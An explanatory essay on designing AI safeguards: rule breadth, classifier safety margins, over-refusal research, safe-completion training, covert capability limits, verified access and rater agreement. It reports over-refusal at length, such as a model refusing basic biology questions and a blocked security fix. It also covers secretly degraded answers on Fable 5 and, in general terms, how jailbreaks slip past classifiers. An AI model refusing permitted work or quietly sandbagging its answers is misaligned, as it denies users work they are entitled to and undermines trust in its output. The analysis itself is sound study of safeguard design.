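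Reasonable operators could disagree about whether blocking one phishing attempt is worth 96 wrongful blocks, the break-even point. If a typical wrongful block wastes a minute of someone's time, 96 of them waste about an hour and a half, which is minor compared with a fraud that could empty a bank account. But most blocked fraudsters can get a similar email elsewhere, so the block prevents much less than the full loss. Some wrongful blocks also do much more harm than wasting a minute, as the bank customer's might.

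The formula also uses a fixed detection rate, although attackers adapt. If they learn about the narrow rule's gaps and it then blocks only 40 of the 100 harmful exchanges, the blanket rule blocks 59 more, with the same 1,831 extra wrongful blocks. The break-even point then drops to about 31. An operator who measures a narrow rule only on the day it goes live will probably overestimate how well it works.

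### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic combines breadth of both kinds in the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, according to how much they offer attackers compared with defenders:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
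| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, security awareness training | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

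The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic acknowledges this and bans them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. In the high-risk category, the text of a request may give no indication of whether the work is legitimate. A penetration tester and an attacker could type the same words, and they differ only in who they are and whether the system's owner has given permission.

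Anthropic's treatment of vulnerability finding is closer to one of Kaplow's standards than to a rule. Anthropic considers the work high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the same flaws, and low-risk otherwise. Applying that test requires knowing what other models can do, which changes as developers release new ones.

The precautionary blocks in the low-risk category are part of Anthropic's safety margin. Anthropic says a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company can widen or shrink the margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. In the formula, a wider margin raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

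The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Without one, the classifier's boundary would be right beside the harmful requests, so a slight change of wording could get one through. With a wide margin, a technique that works only on requests near the boundary gets through only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as this kind of technique. The margin gives weaker protection against a universal jailbreak, which works on the whole class of requests, including the harmful ones.

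The margin inconveniences ordinary users every day, even when nobody is attacking the model. It is hard to judge how much, because Anthropic's account describes how its classifiers are supposed to treat each category but gives no error rates. "A large fraction" of low-risk requests could mean a fifth or four-fifths.

### How Anthropic narrowed its biology rule

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with a broad rule that blocked almost all biology queries. Its own assessments had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Legitimate and harmful work are hard to tell apart in biology. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components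 of snake venom. An attacker can present a dangerous task as research of this kind.

The refusals drew press coverage within a day, including The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). The technology site The Verge tested the model on simple questions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on those tests, Fable 5 declined to describe a cell membrane, say what mitochondria are or explain what causes hay fever, but sometimes answered "What is DNA?" and "What is cancer?". The system passed the refused questions to the older Opus 4.8, which answered nearly all of them in full.

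Those occasional answers are slight evidence that blanket rules are not easy to apply. "Block almost all biology" is a very simple rule, yet a learned classifier applied it unevenly to questions that were obviously about biology. Fable 5 also discussed chemistry much more freely. For instance, it described the explosive TNT but withheld how to make it, as it would under a narrow rule.

Anthropic defends launching with a broad rule by arguing that a precise classifier takes many rounds of work, and that waiting for one would have kept Fable 5 from all its users for weeks or months. The great majority of them never ask about biology, and the broad rule let them use the model in the meantime. The decision was reasonable if Anthropic's assessment of the danger was right, and the fallback to Opus 4.8 made each wrongful block much less disruptive than an outright refusal would have been.

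In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier. Its staff rewrote the classifier constitution, describing the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised text. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it gives clinicians more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, now to Opus 5, so professional researchers can't use Fable 5 for most of their work.

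This is a rare public example of an operator narrowing a rule by adding detail. Much of the original breadth proved unnecessary once somebody had written out the exemptions. The 85% figure includes every fallback, whether or not the block was justified, so it doesn't measure how much harm the new classifier misses.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the old classifier produced 10,000 fallbacks a day, ten of them on harmful requests, and the new one produces 1,500. That is an 85% reduction whether the new classifier catches all ten harmful requests or misses all ten, because harmful requests this rare hardly affect the total.

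Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It published no detection rates from before or after the change, and no measure of how well the new classifier resists jailbreaks. A classifier can produce fewer fallbacks because it has become better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, or because the operator has reduced the safety margin. Anthropic says the update did both. Without the detection rates, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, which matters because a smaller safety margin lets more harm through.

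### Why models refuse harmless requests

A written rule may be narrow while the model behaves as if it were broad. Researchers measure this with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) describes two of the standard collections. XSTest (2023) has 250 such prompts, written by hand and checked by experts. OR-Bench (2024) is much larger because a language model generated its prompts from toxic seed words and other models checked them. Both also include truly harmful prompts, so a model can't score well just by answering everything.

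A common test question is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, refused to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process", evidently because it had learned to react to the word "kill".

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) explains how refusal training can produce this reaction. Most of the words in a harmful training request are harmless. In one example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers, only the deception is objectionable. But the model is trained to refuse the whole request, so it may also learn to associate refusal with "create a video" or even "can you help me". The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

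To test the explanation, the researchers took harmful training requests and had GPT-4o remove the harm while keeping everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and retrieve them. They then took a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and gave it the cleaned-up ones. Before this training, it refused fewer than 4% of them. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. Mixing in ordinary instructions with helpful answers reduced this to 71%, and rewording the cleaned-up requests until they barely resembled the originals reduced it further, to 45%. As the explanation predicts, the model refused less often when the requests were less similar to its training examples.

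The remedy was to put the cleaned-up requests into the training data with helpful answers. Using 248 of them in place of about 22,000 general instructions cut the model's refusals of school maths problems from 96% to 1%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that got through on one benchmark from 1.4% to 8%. The researchers worked with small models and detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial products. The mechanism is more general, though, and the hurried rule against fiction about fraud has the same problem, because a model trained on many refusals of requests for crime scenes may learn to refuse crime scenes in general.

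Lu and colleagues found that as a single model goes through this training, its refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that look harmful rise together. By the time two of their models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, they were also refusing over 20% of the harmless lookalikes. Training on one prompt changes a model's response to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the network treats the two. The researchers measured this similarity by how far training on each prompt would move the network's weights in the same direction. Harmful prompts and their lookalikes were highly similar by this measure throughout training, so refusals spread from one to the other.

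The researchers then added a stage before the refusal training in which the model learned to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3 answered rose from 59% to 85%, while its safety on harmful prompts fell only from 93% to 91%. Changing the threshold alone could not have made the model so much less restrictive with so little loss of safety. The model did, however, do somewhat worse on several tests of general knowledge.

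### Whether stricter models are safer

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with public weights to see whether those that refuse the most harmless requests also comply with the fewest harmful ones, as they would if every model faced the same trade-off. They collected over seven million answers to prompts from four benchmarks, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and had other language models label each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one.

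The two rates were almost uncorrelated. The correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no linear relationship, was −0.032 (p = 0.89). Some of the results on OR-Bench show how varied the models were:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
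| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek are consistent with a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both. An operator who saw only that Airavata refused four in ten harmless prompts might have thought it was the safest of the group.

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, though. Its refusal rate is more than three times the next highest, and leaving it out of the OR-Bench results changes r to about −0.38. That is a modest tendency for stricter models to be safer, but with so few models it could be chance. The measure of harm is also unreliable. The two models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals (r = 0.990) but much less on how often each model complied harmfully (r = 0.356), and such noise tends to hide a correlation. The audit also left out commercial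 models such as Claude and GPT, and its benchmarks mostly contain plain harmful prompts rather than elaborate jailbreaks. The data support the claim that refusing more doesn't guarantee safety, but not the claim that it makes no difference.

The audit is compatible with what Lu and colleagues found. More refusal training makes a given model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless lookalikes, so the operator trades one error for the other. But models differ in how well they tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and a model that does this well can make fewer errors of both kinds. The cost formula compares rules as the operator's current model or classifier applies them. In the invented example, if a better classifier let the narrow rule catch 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges with the same 70 wrongful blocks, the blanket rule would stop only four more. A miss would then have to be about 458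 times as bad as a wrongful block, rather than 96 times, before the blanket rule was worth having.

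## What the model should do when the rule applies

Under a rule against ready-to-send phishing emails, the model could refuse the novelist's request altogether, or write the scene and leave out the email. The operator should choose the response separately from deciding how broad the rule is, because the response determines how much a legitimate user loses when the rule wrongly blocks a request.

A milder response than a full refusal can make a broad rule easier to justify. In the invented comparison of a blanket rule with a narrow one, the blanket rule was better only if a miss was worse than about 96 wrongful blocks, assuming that every wrongful block did as much harm as a full refusal. If the model instead gives a partial answer that does a harmless user only a fifth as much harm, and partial answers work as well as refusals at preventing the harm the rule targets, a miss has to be worse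 than only about 19 wrongful refusals.

### Six ways to respond

The operator has at least six options when the novelist asks for the scene with the complete email:

| Response | What the novelist gets | What a fraudster gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing | Nothing usable, but immediate notice that this wording failed |
| Safe completion | The scene without a usable email | The same scene, plus any detail the model fails to leave out |
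| Fallback | Whatever a weaker model writes | The email, if the weaker model will write it |
| Warning or suspension | A warning, and perhaps no access for a day | A delay, until they open another account |
| Verified access | No email without proof of a professional need | The email, if they deceive the reviewers or steal a verified account |
| Logging without blocking | The scene and the email | The email, and some risk that the operator will find out later |

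Refusal is the best choice when no part of the request is harmless, for instance when a user asks for the phishing email and adds that they want to rob the bank's customers. Refusing the novelist is wasteful, since most of the chapter was harmless. Safe completion takes very little away from the novel, because readers don't need a working phishing email to follow the plot. It is less useful to the security officer, who wanted the email itself and may get only a list of warning signs.

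With a fallback, the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with fallbacks to Opus 4.8 for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for suspected distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). Users still got an answer, and the system notified them of each fallback. Under 5% of sessions involved one.

An attacker still gets an answer when the system falls back to Opus, so the fallback protects only if Opus can't complete the request. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A fallback therefore works for advanced hacking but not for phishing, because even weak models write fluent emails. The weaker model would need its own rule against phishing, or it would write the email instead.

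If the operator logs requests without blocking them, every user still gets an answer, and the operator looks for misuse afterwards. One request for a phishing email in a novel might mean nothing, but forty from the same account, each naming a different bank, would be hard to explain as fiction. The drawback is that users lose some privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic. It says the data help it detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives, and that it won't train models on them. Logging alone is a poor choice when one answer could do great harm, since the operator would learn of it too late.

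These responses can also be combined. The model might write the scene without the email while the system logs the request, and the operator might suspend the account only if the log shows a pattern.

### Training before safe completion

In early refusal training, developers sorted prompts into safe and unsafe, then trained the model to comply with the safe ones and refuse the others.

OpenAI illustrates the weakness of this method with its earlier model o3 and the question about igniting fireworks. The model gave a full technical answer when the question was worded neutrally, like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. It had learned to judge how the user's intention sounded, which is the part of a request that a jailbreak can most easily change.

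Rule-based rewards, one of two refinements OpenAI developed in 2024, break a written policy into separate clauses and score the model's answers against them. In the phishing case, one clause might require the answer to contain no usable email, and another might require it not to accuse the user of fraud. The model then gets more precise feedback than a single mark for refusing or complying.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3, trains a model to reason about the policy before it answers. The developer creates the training examples in four steps:

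1. It attaches the relevant policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model works through the policy in writing and then answers.
3. A second model, acting as judge, discards the examples with unsafe answers.
4. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

The final examples leave out the policy, so the model has to learn its content and can later apply it without seeing the text. Then, during reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the model still has to decide whether to comply or refuse, and the reward still depends on whether it refused correctly.

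### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's safe-completion training keeps the four steps but gives the model three possible responses. The model can answer directly if the request is harmless. It can give general guidance without operational detail if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't ban it. Or it can decline, briefly explain why and suggest an alternative.

The main change is in the reinforcement learning. One grader gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mean minor or borderline violations. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

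r = h × s

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, the novelist's request might produce these rewards:

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with the complete email | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Scene with most of the email, but no request for a password | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
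| Scene without a usable email | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Training on these rewards pushes the model towards writing the scene without a usable email. Multiplying the scores matters because adding them would give the complete email 1.0 and the curt refusal 1.1, which are almost the same. With multiplication, a response with a safety score of zero earns a reward of zero, however helpful it is.

The product allows helpfulness to make up for a small violation. An answer with h = 1.0 and s = 0.9 earns 0.90, more than the perfectly safe scene. The method therefore relies on a safety grader that heavily marks down even partly usable emails.

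OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to suit the new training. Under the old version, the model had to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new test is whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation. For example, the model may describe commonly known methods of car theft in broad terms, but not give detailed guidance. If a user openly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

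An attacker can avoid that refusal by hiding their intention, as the user with the novel may have done. If the model follows the policy, the attacker still gets only the restricted answer, because the limit on detail doesn't depend on why they asked.

### GPT-5 compared with o3

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. In a controlled experiment, it trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is more realistic but less informative about what caused any difference, since GPT-5 was also newer and more capable.

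The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers from each model to every prompt. An automatic grader rated GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. However, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, which matters for phishing. OpenAI thinks these extra failures were probably minor.

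Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improves much more than safety. Most of the helpfulness gain comes from the training method, since the helpfulness gap within the controlled pair is nearly as wide as the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

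The automatic helpfulness scores are harder to interpret. On malicious prompts, safe completion raised them by more than one point on a four-point scale. But flat refusals got the lowest score and answers with safety advice scored higher, though a paragraph on the dangers of fraud is not much help to someone who asked for a phishing email. Safe-completion training rewards that kind of advice, so part of the gain came from how the scale was defined.

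OpenAI also graded the harm in each unsafe answer the models gave to 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Less harmful failures are an advantage over refusal training, where a model that fails to refuse tends to comply in full. A model that has learned to leave out details may still leave out some of them when it misjudges the request.

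### When general answers are still unsafe

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models adjust their help to the user's purpose. It uses benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each of 115 tasks, keeping the subject and level of detail as similar as possible. Averages over thousands of unrelated prompts can't isolate the effect of purpose, because the harmful prompts may also differ from the harmless ones in subject and difficulty. The paper adds four rewordings of each dual-use prompt and tests 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

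For phishing, a set might consist of a bank employee's request for a genuine security notice, an unexplained request for an urgent message to a bank's customers, and a request for a message to steal those customers' passwords. A model passes only if its answers to all three are safe. Every model did worse by this standard than by its average over single prompts, and some models with similar averages differed considerably in how many sets they passed.

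Rewording the dual-use prompts often changed whether the models answered safely. Averaged over the models, all five wordings got safe answers in 53% of the sets and unsafe answers in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the answers were safe for some wordings and unsafe for others. So in nearly half the sets, a user who tried all five wordings would have received at least one unsafe answer without any elaborate jailbreak.

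Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, which is a problem for safe completion, OpenAI's method, because it recommends general guidance for restricted subjects. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an answer can leave out every procedure and still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. For example, a general account of why people trust messages from their bank could help a fraudster. A safer task would be to explain how customers can check such a message, which the model could do in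 as much detail as the user liked.

The table doesn't prove that being general makes an answer more dangerous, because the models may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest prompts and direct answers to prompts that seemed mild. A fair comparison would have the same model answer the same prompt in each way. The rate for safer versions of the task is also low partly by definition, because an answer counts as one only if the model has already moved away from the risky request.

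The researchers then showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models usually chose an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to recognise the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, although it had given neither when it first answered. The question may have made it more cautious than usual, but the result fits the general finding that a model can state a rule and still break it.

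GPT-5.4 generated the benchmark's prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and graded the answers, including its own. On dual-use prompts, Claude's harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while the human raters differed from each other by an average of 0.56. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 19% and 58% is too large to dismiss.

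### The wording of a refusal

The refusals used to train a model can be part of why it turns away harmless users. Xue and colleagues traced some over-refusal to harmless phrases in the training requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied the training answers. A typical answer begins with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives reasons. They trained separate copies of the same model on different parts of these answers, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions for each copy.

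For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the results were as follows. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and the harmful ones from a benchmark called MaliciousInstruct:

| Training answers contained | Harmless lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 5% |

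The model answered far more of the harmless prompts when it was trained on refusals without the stock sentence. A copy trained on complete refusals wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, while a copy trained only on the reasons for refusing gave cheerful instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the second copy gave no instructions and described the danger and the law instead.

The sentence's meaning is only part of the explanation. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal at the start of every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. The model seems to learn any fixed opening easily and then associate it with alarming words such as "kill". Using 15 different refusal sentences raised the figure to 55%.

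Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as small, and on most of their tests it was. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, the copy trained only on reasons complied 20% of the time on average, and the copy trained on complete refusals 21%. But the reasons-only copy's compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, and the same change raised a Mistral model's compliance from 0% to 6%. The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large commercial model.

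The finding is easy to apply. An operator that trains its own model to decline phishing requests can use the training answers to explain what is wrong with a finished email in a bank's name, and leave out the standard apology. Users would also learn which part of their request caused the problem.

### Hidden limits on Fable 5

A model can also limit its help without telling the user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train large language models. The company described these limits in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. The system would make Fable's answers less effective by altering the prompt, shifting the network's internal activations or adding a small set of extra weights. It would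 not notify the user or fall back to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the measure "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and developers using the API would receive a reason.

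In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. After the change, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

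A fraudster who sees a refusal does know to try other words, and one who receives a deliberately clumsy phishing email may not realise that a safeguard caused it. But the fraudster can compare the email with another model's, or just send it. The security officer would be worse off than with a refusal, because the staff would train on an unrealistic example and be less prepared for a real attack.

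Errors in hidden limits are also hard to find, because people can't complain about a block they don't know about. Outsiders could not have checked Anthropic's claim of very few false positives. Once users know that a model sometimes secretly weakens its answers, they have reason to doubt any poor answer it gives, even on subjects the limits don't cover.

Making the limits visible did not satisfy critics who objected to the rule itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely.

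A visible block can still be unhelpful. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, April 2026) describes how Helton asked Anthropic's coding assistant about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The assistant returned an error saying that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. A message to the novelist could be more useful, without helping a fraudster much, if it explained that the system doesn't write ready-to-send emails in a bank's name and offered the scene without one. It doesn't need to reveal which words or score triggered the rule.

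### Verified access for professionals

Verification gives the operator evidence about who is asking, which the text of a request rarely contains. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. It had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
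|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but reviews currently take longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

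Individuals must have a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that apply for Red Team Access must prove their experience, undergo background checks and have strong login security, because a verified account is worth stealing. Anthropic still bans some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and it can withdraw access at any time. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

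OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu reports joining both OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's.

Biologists have gained access more slowly. Professional research still triggered fallbacks after Anthropic narrowed its biology rule in August. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program offers approved researchers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. An IntuitionLabs article on the models Anthropic released in September 2026 described the program as invite-only. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants. Biologists without an invitation have therefore had no equivalent of the two-day application open to security researchers.

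Some of the people whom these programmes should help resent them. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one with a simple fix, but a safeguard stopped it before the problem was solved. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of acceptance. The post adds that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use open-weight models with their safeguards removed. The engineer then used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to prove the problem existed, fix it and verify the fix.

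Some of this is not quite right. Anthropic generally requires data retention from participants, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. The company also says that everyday tasks such as reviewing code and patching known issues don't require verification. But that makes the complaint more serious, because the engineer was doing something very close to what Anthropic intends to allow. Verification wasn't meant for that case, so a more accurate classifier is the better remedy.

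The argument about criminals depends on what other models can do. If GLM 5.3 can do the same work, blocking that work on Claude prevents little harm and sends honest users elsewhere. When only the most capable models can do a task, blocking it denies attackers help they can't easily get from an open-weight model.

An expensive verification scheme makes little sense for phishing, because any fraudster can find another model that will write the email. It might be enough for a firm to prove that it controls its email domain. The operator could then let the firm's security staff create realistic training emails addressed only to that domain. The novelist would not need to prove anything or receive a working email, so the safe completion would remain the right response.

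### Warnings and suspensions

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures that act on the user as well as the request. When someone tries to use ChatGPT to find or produce material that sexualises children, a warning interrupts them, explains the consequences and directs them to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Specialist support stays available during the suspension. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI consulted child-protection organisations, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, on the design.

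A refusal alone would withhold the material but let the user try another wording immediately. The suspension interrupts those attempts, and the offer of help may reach someone who would not have looked for it. Neither prevents a determined person from opening a second account or using another company's model.

Such a severe response is easier to defend here than for most harms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for this material. But survivors, worried parents, teachers and others have good reasons to discuss abuse, and a mistaken warning could hurt them badly, so the rule must distinguish requests for the material from conversations about the subject. Results from OpenAI's detector for abusive images, released the same day, suggest why a flag alone shouldn't close an account. At invideo AI, which tested the detector early, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

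A 24-hour suspension would be a bad first response to the phishing request. The user may well be a novelist, and a single request provides almost no evidence either way. If the same user then asked for versions of the email posing as several other banks, with less of the story each time, a warning would be reasonable, followed by a suspension if the requests continued.

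## Writing the rule so that people and machines apply it alike

Once an operator has decided what the rule covers and how the model should respond, it has to write the rule down for filters and for people who took no part in those decisions. These people label training examples or handle complaints from blocked users. If two people or filters apply the same words differently, whether the novelist gets a scene or a refusal depends on which of them handles the request. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. The company was releasing policies on six kinds of risk to teenagers, such as dangerous challenges, for other developers to adapt.

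### Features that readers can see

An enforceable rule depends on features of the exchange rather than on the user's intention. Many phrases about intent can be replaced with something a reader can check:

| Wording that depends on intent | Wording that depends on the text |
|---|---|
| Messages meant to deceive | Messages that name a bank or public body as their author |
| Content for stealing accounts | Messages that ask the recipient for a password or PIN |
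| Templates for criminal use | Messages that someone could send after changing only names, dates and links |

The narrow rule from the earlier comparison bans ready-to-send messages that pose as a trusted sender and ask for passwords or money. The words "pose as" still make the rule depend on the user's intention, since a plumber who wants a payment reminder and a fraudster who wants a fake one could receive exactly the same text. Requests for passwords are easier to judge, because banks tell customers that they never ask for them by email. For requests for money, the operator needs a feature that is common in fraud and rare in honest letters. One candidate is an instruction to pay into a new bank account. Honest firms do change banks, so a rule based on this feature will block some genuine notices.

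The policy also needs an order of precedence for provisions that conflict. When the bank customer asks about a suspicious email, a good answer may quote it in full. A ban on phishing emails would prohibit that answer, but a permission to assess suspicious messages would allow it. Without an order of precedence, each reader will have to choose between the two, and readers may choose differently.

### Measuring agreement between readers

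The operator can test a draft by giving it to two people who didn't write it and having them label the same exchanges separately. Suppose they label 100 answers that mention messages from banks, with these invented results:

| | Second reader: violates | Second reader: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: violates | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First reader: permitted | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

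They agree on 85 of the 100, but two people who labelled at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The first reader marks 30% of the answers as violations and the second marks 25%. Both would by chance mark the same answer as a violation 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time, and both would permit it 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time. So p_e is 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

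The correction matters most when violations are rare. Suppose the readers label 1,000 exchanges from ordinary traffic. Both flag the same two, and each also flags nine that the other permits. They agree on 98.2% of the exchanges, yet kappa is only about 0.17 because they rarely flag the same exchange. It is therefore better to draw most of the sample from borderline exchanges, where the rule's wording affects the decision.

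Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that two of the researchers labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its published policy, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.813. Hired readers who knew the project less well might have agreed less.

High agreement doesn't make a rule good. Two readers would agree almost perfectly on how to apply "block every answer that contains the word bank", but the rule would be absurd. Kappa shows only whether the rule's wording determines the verdict, so the operator still has to check that the verdicts are right.

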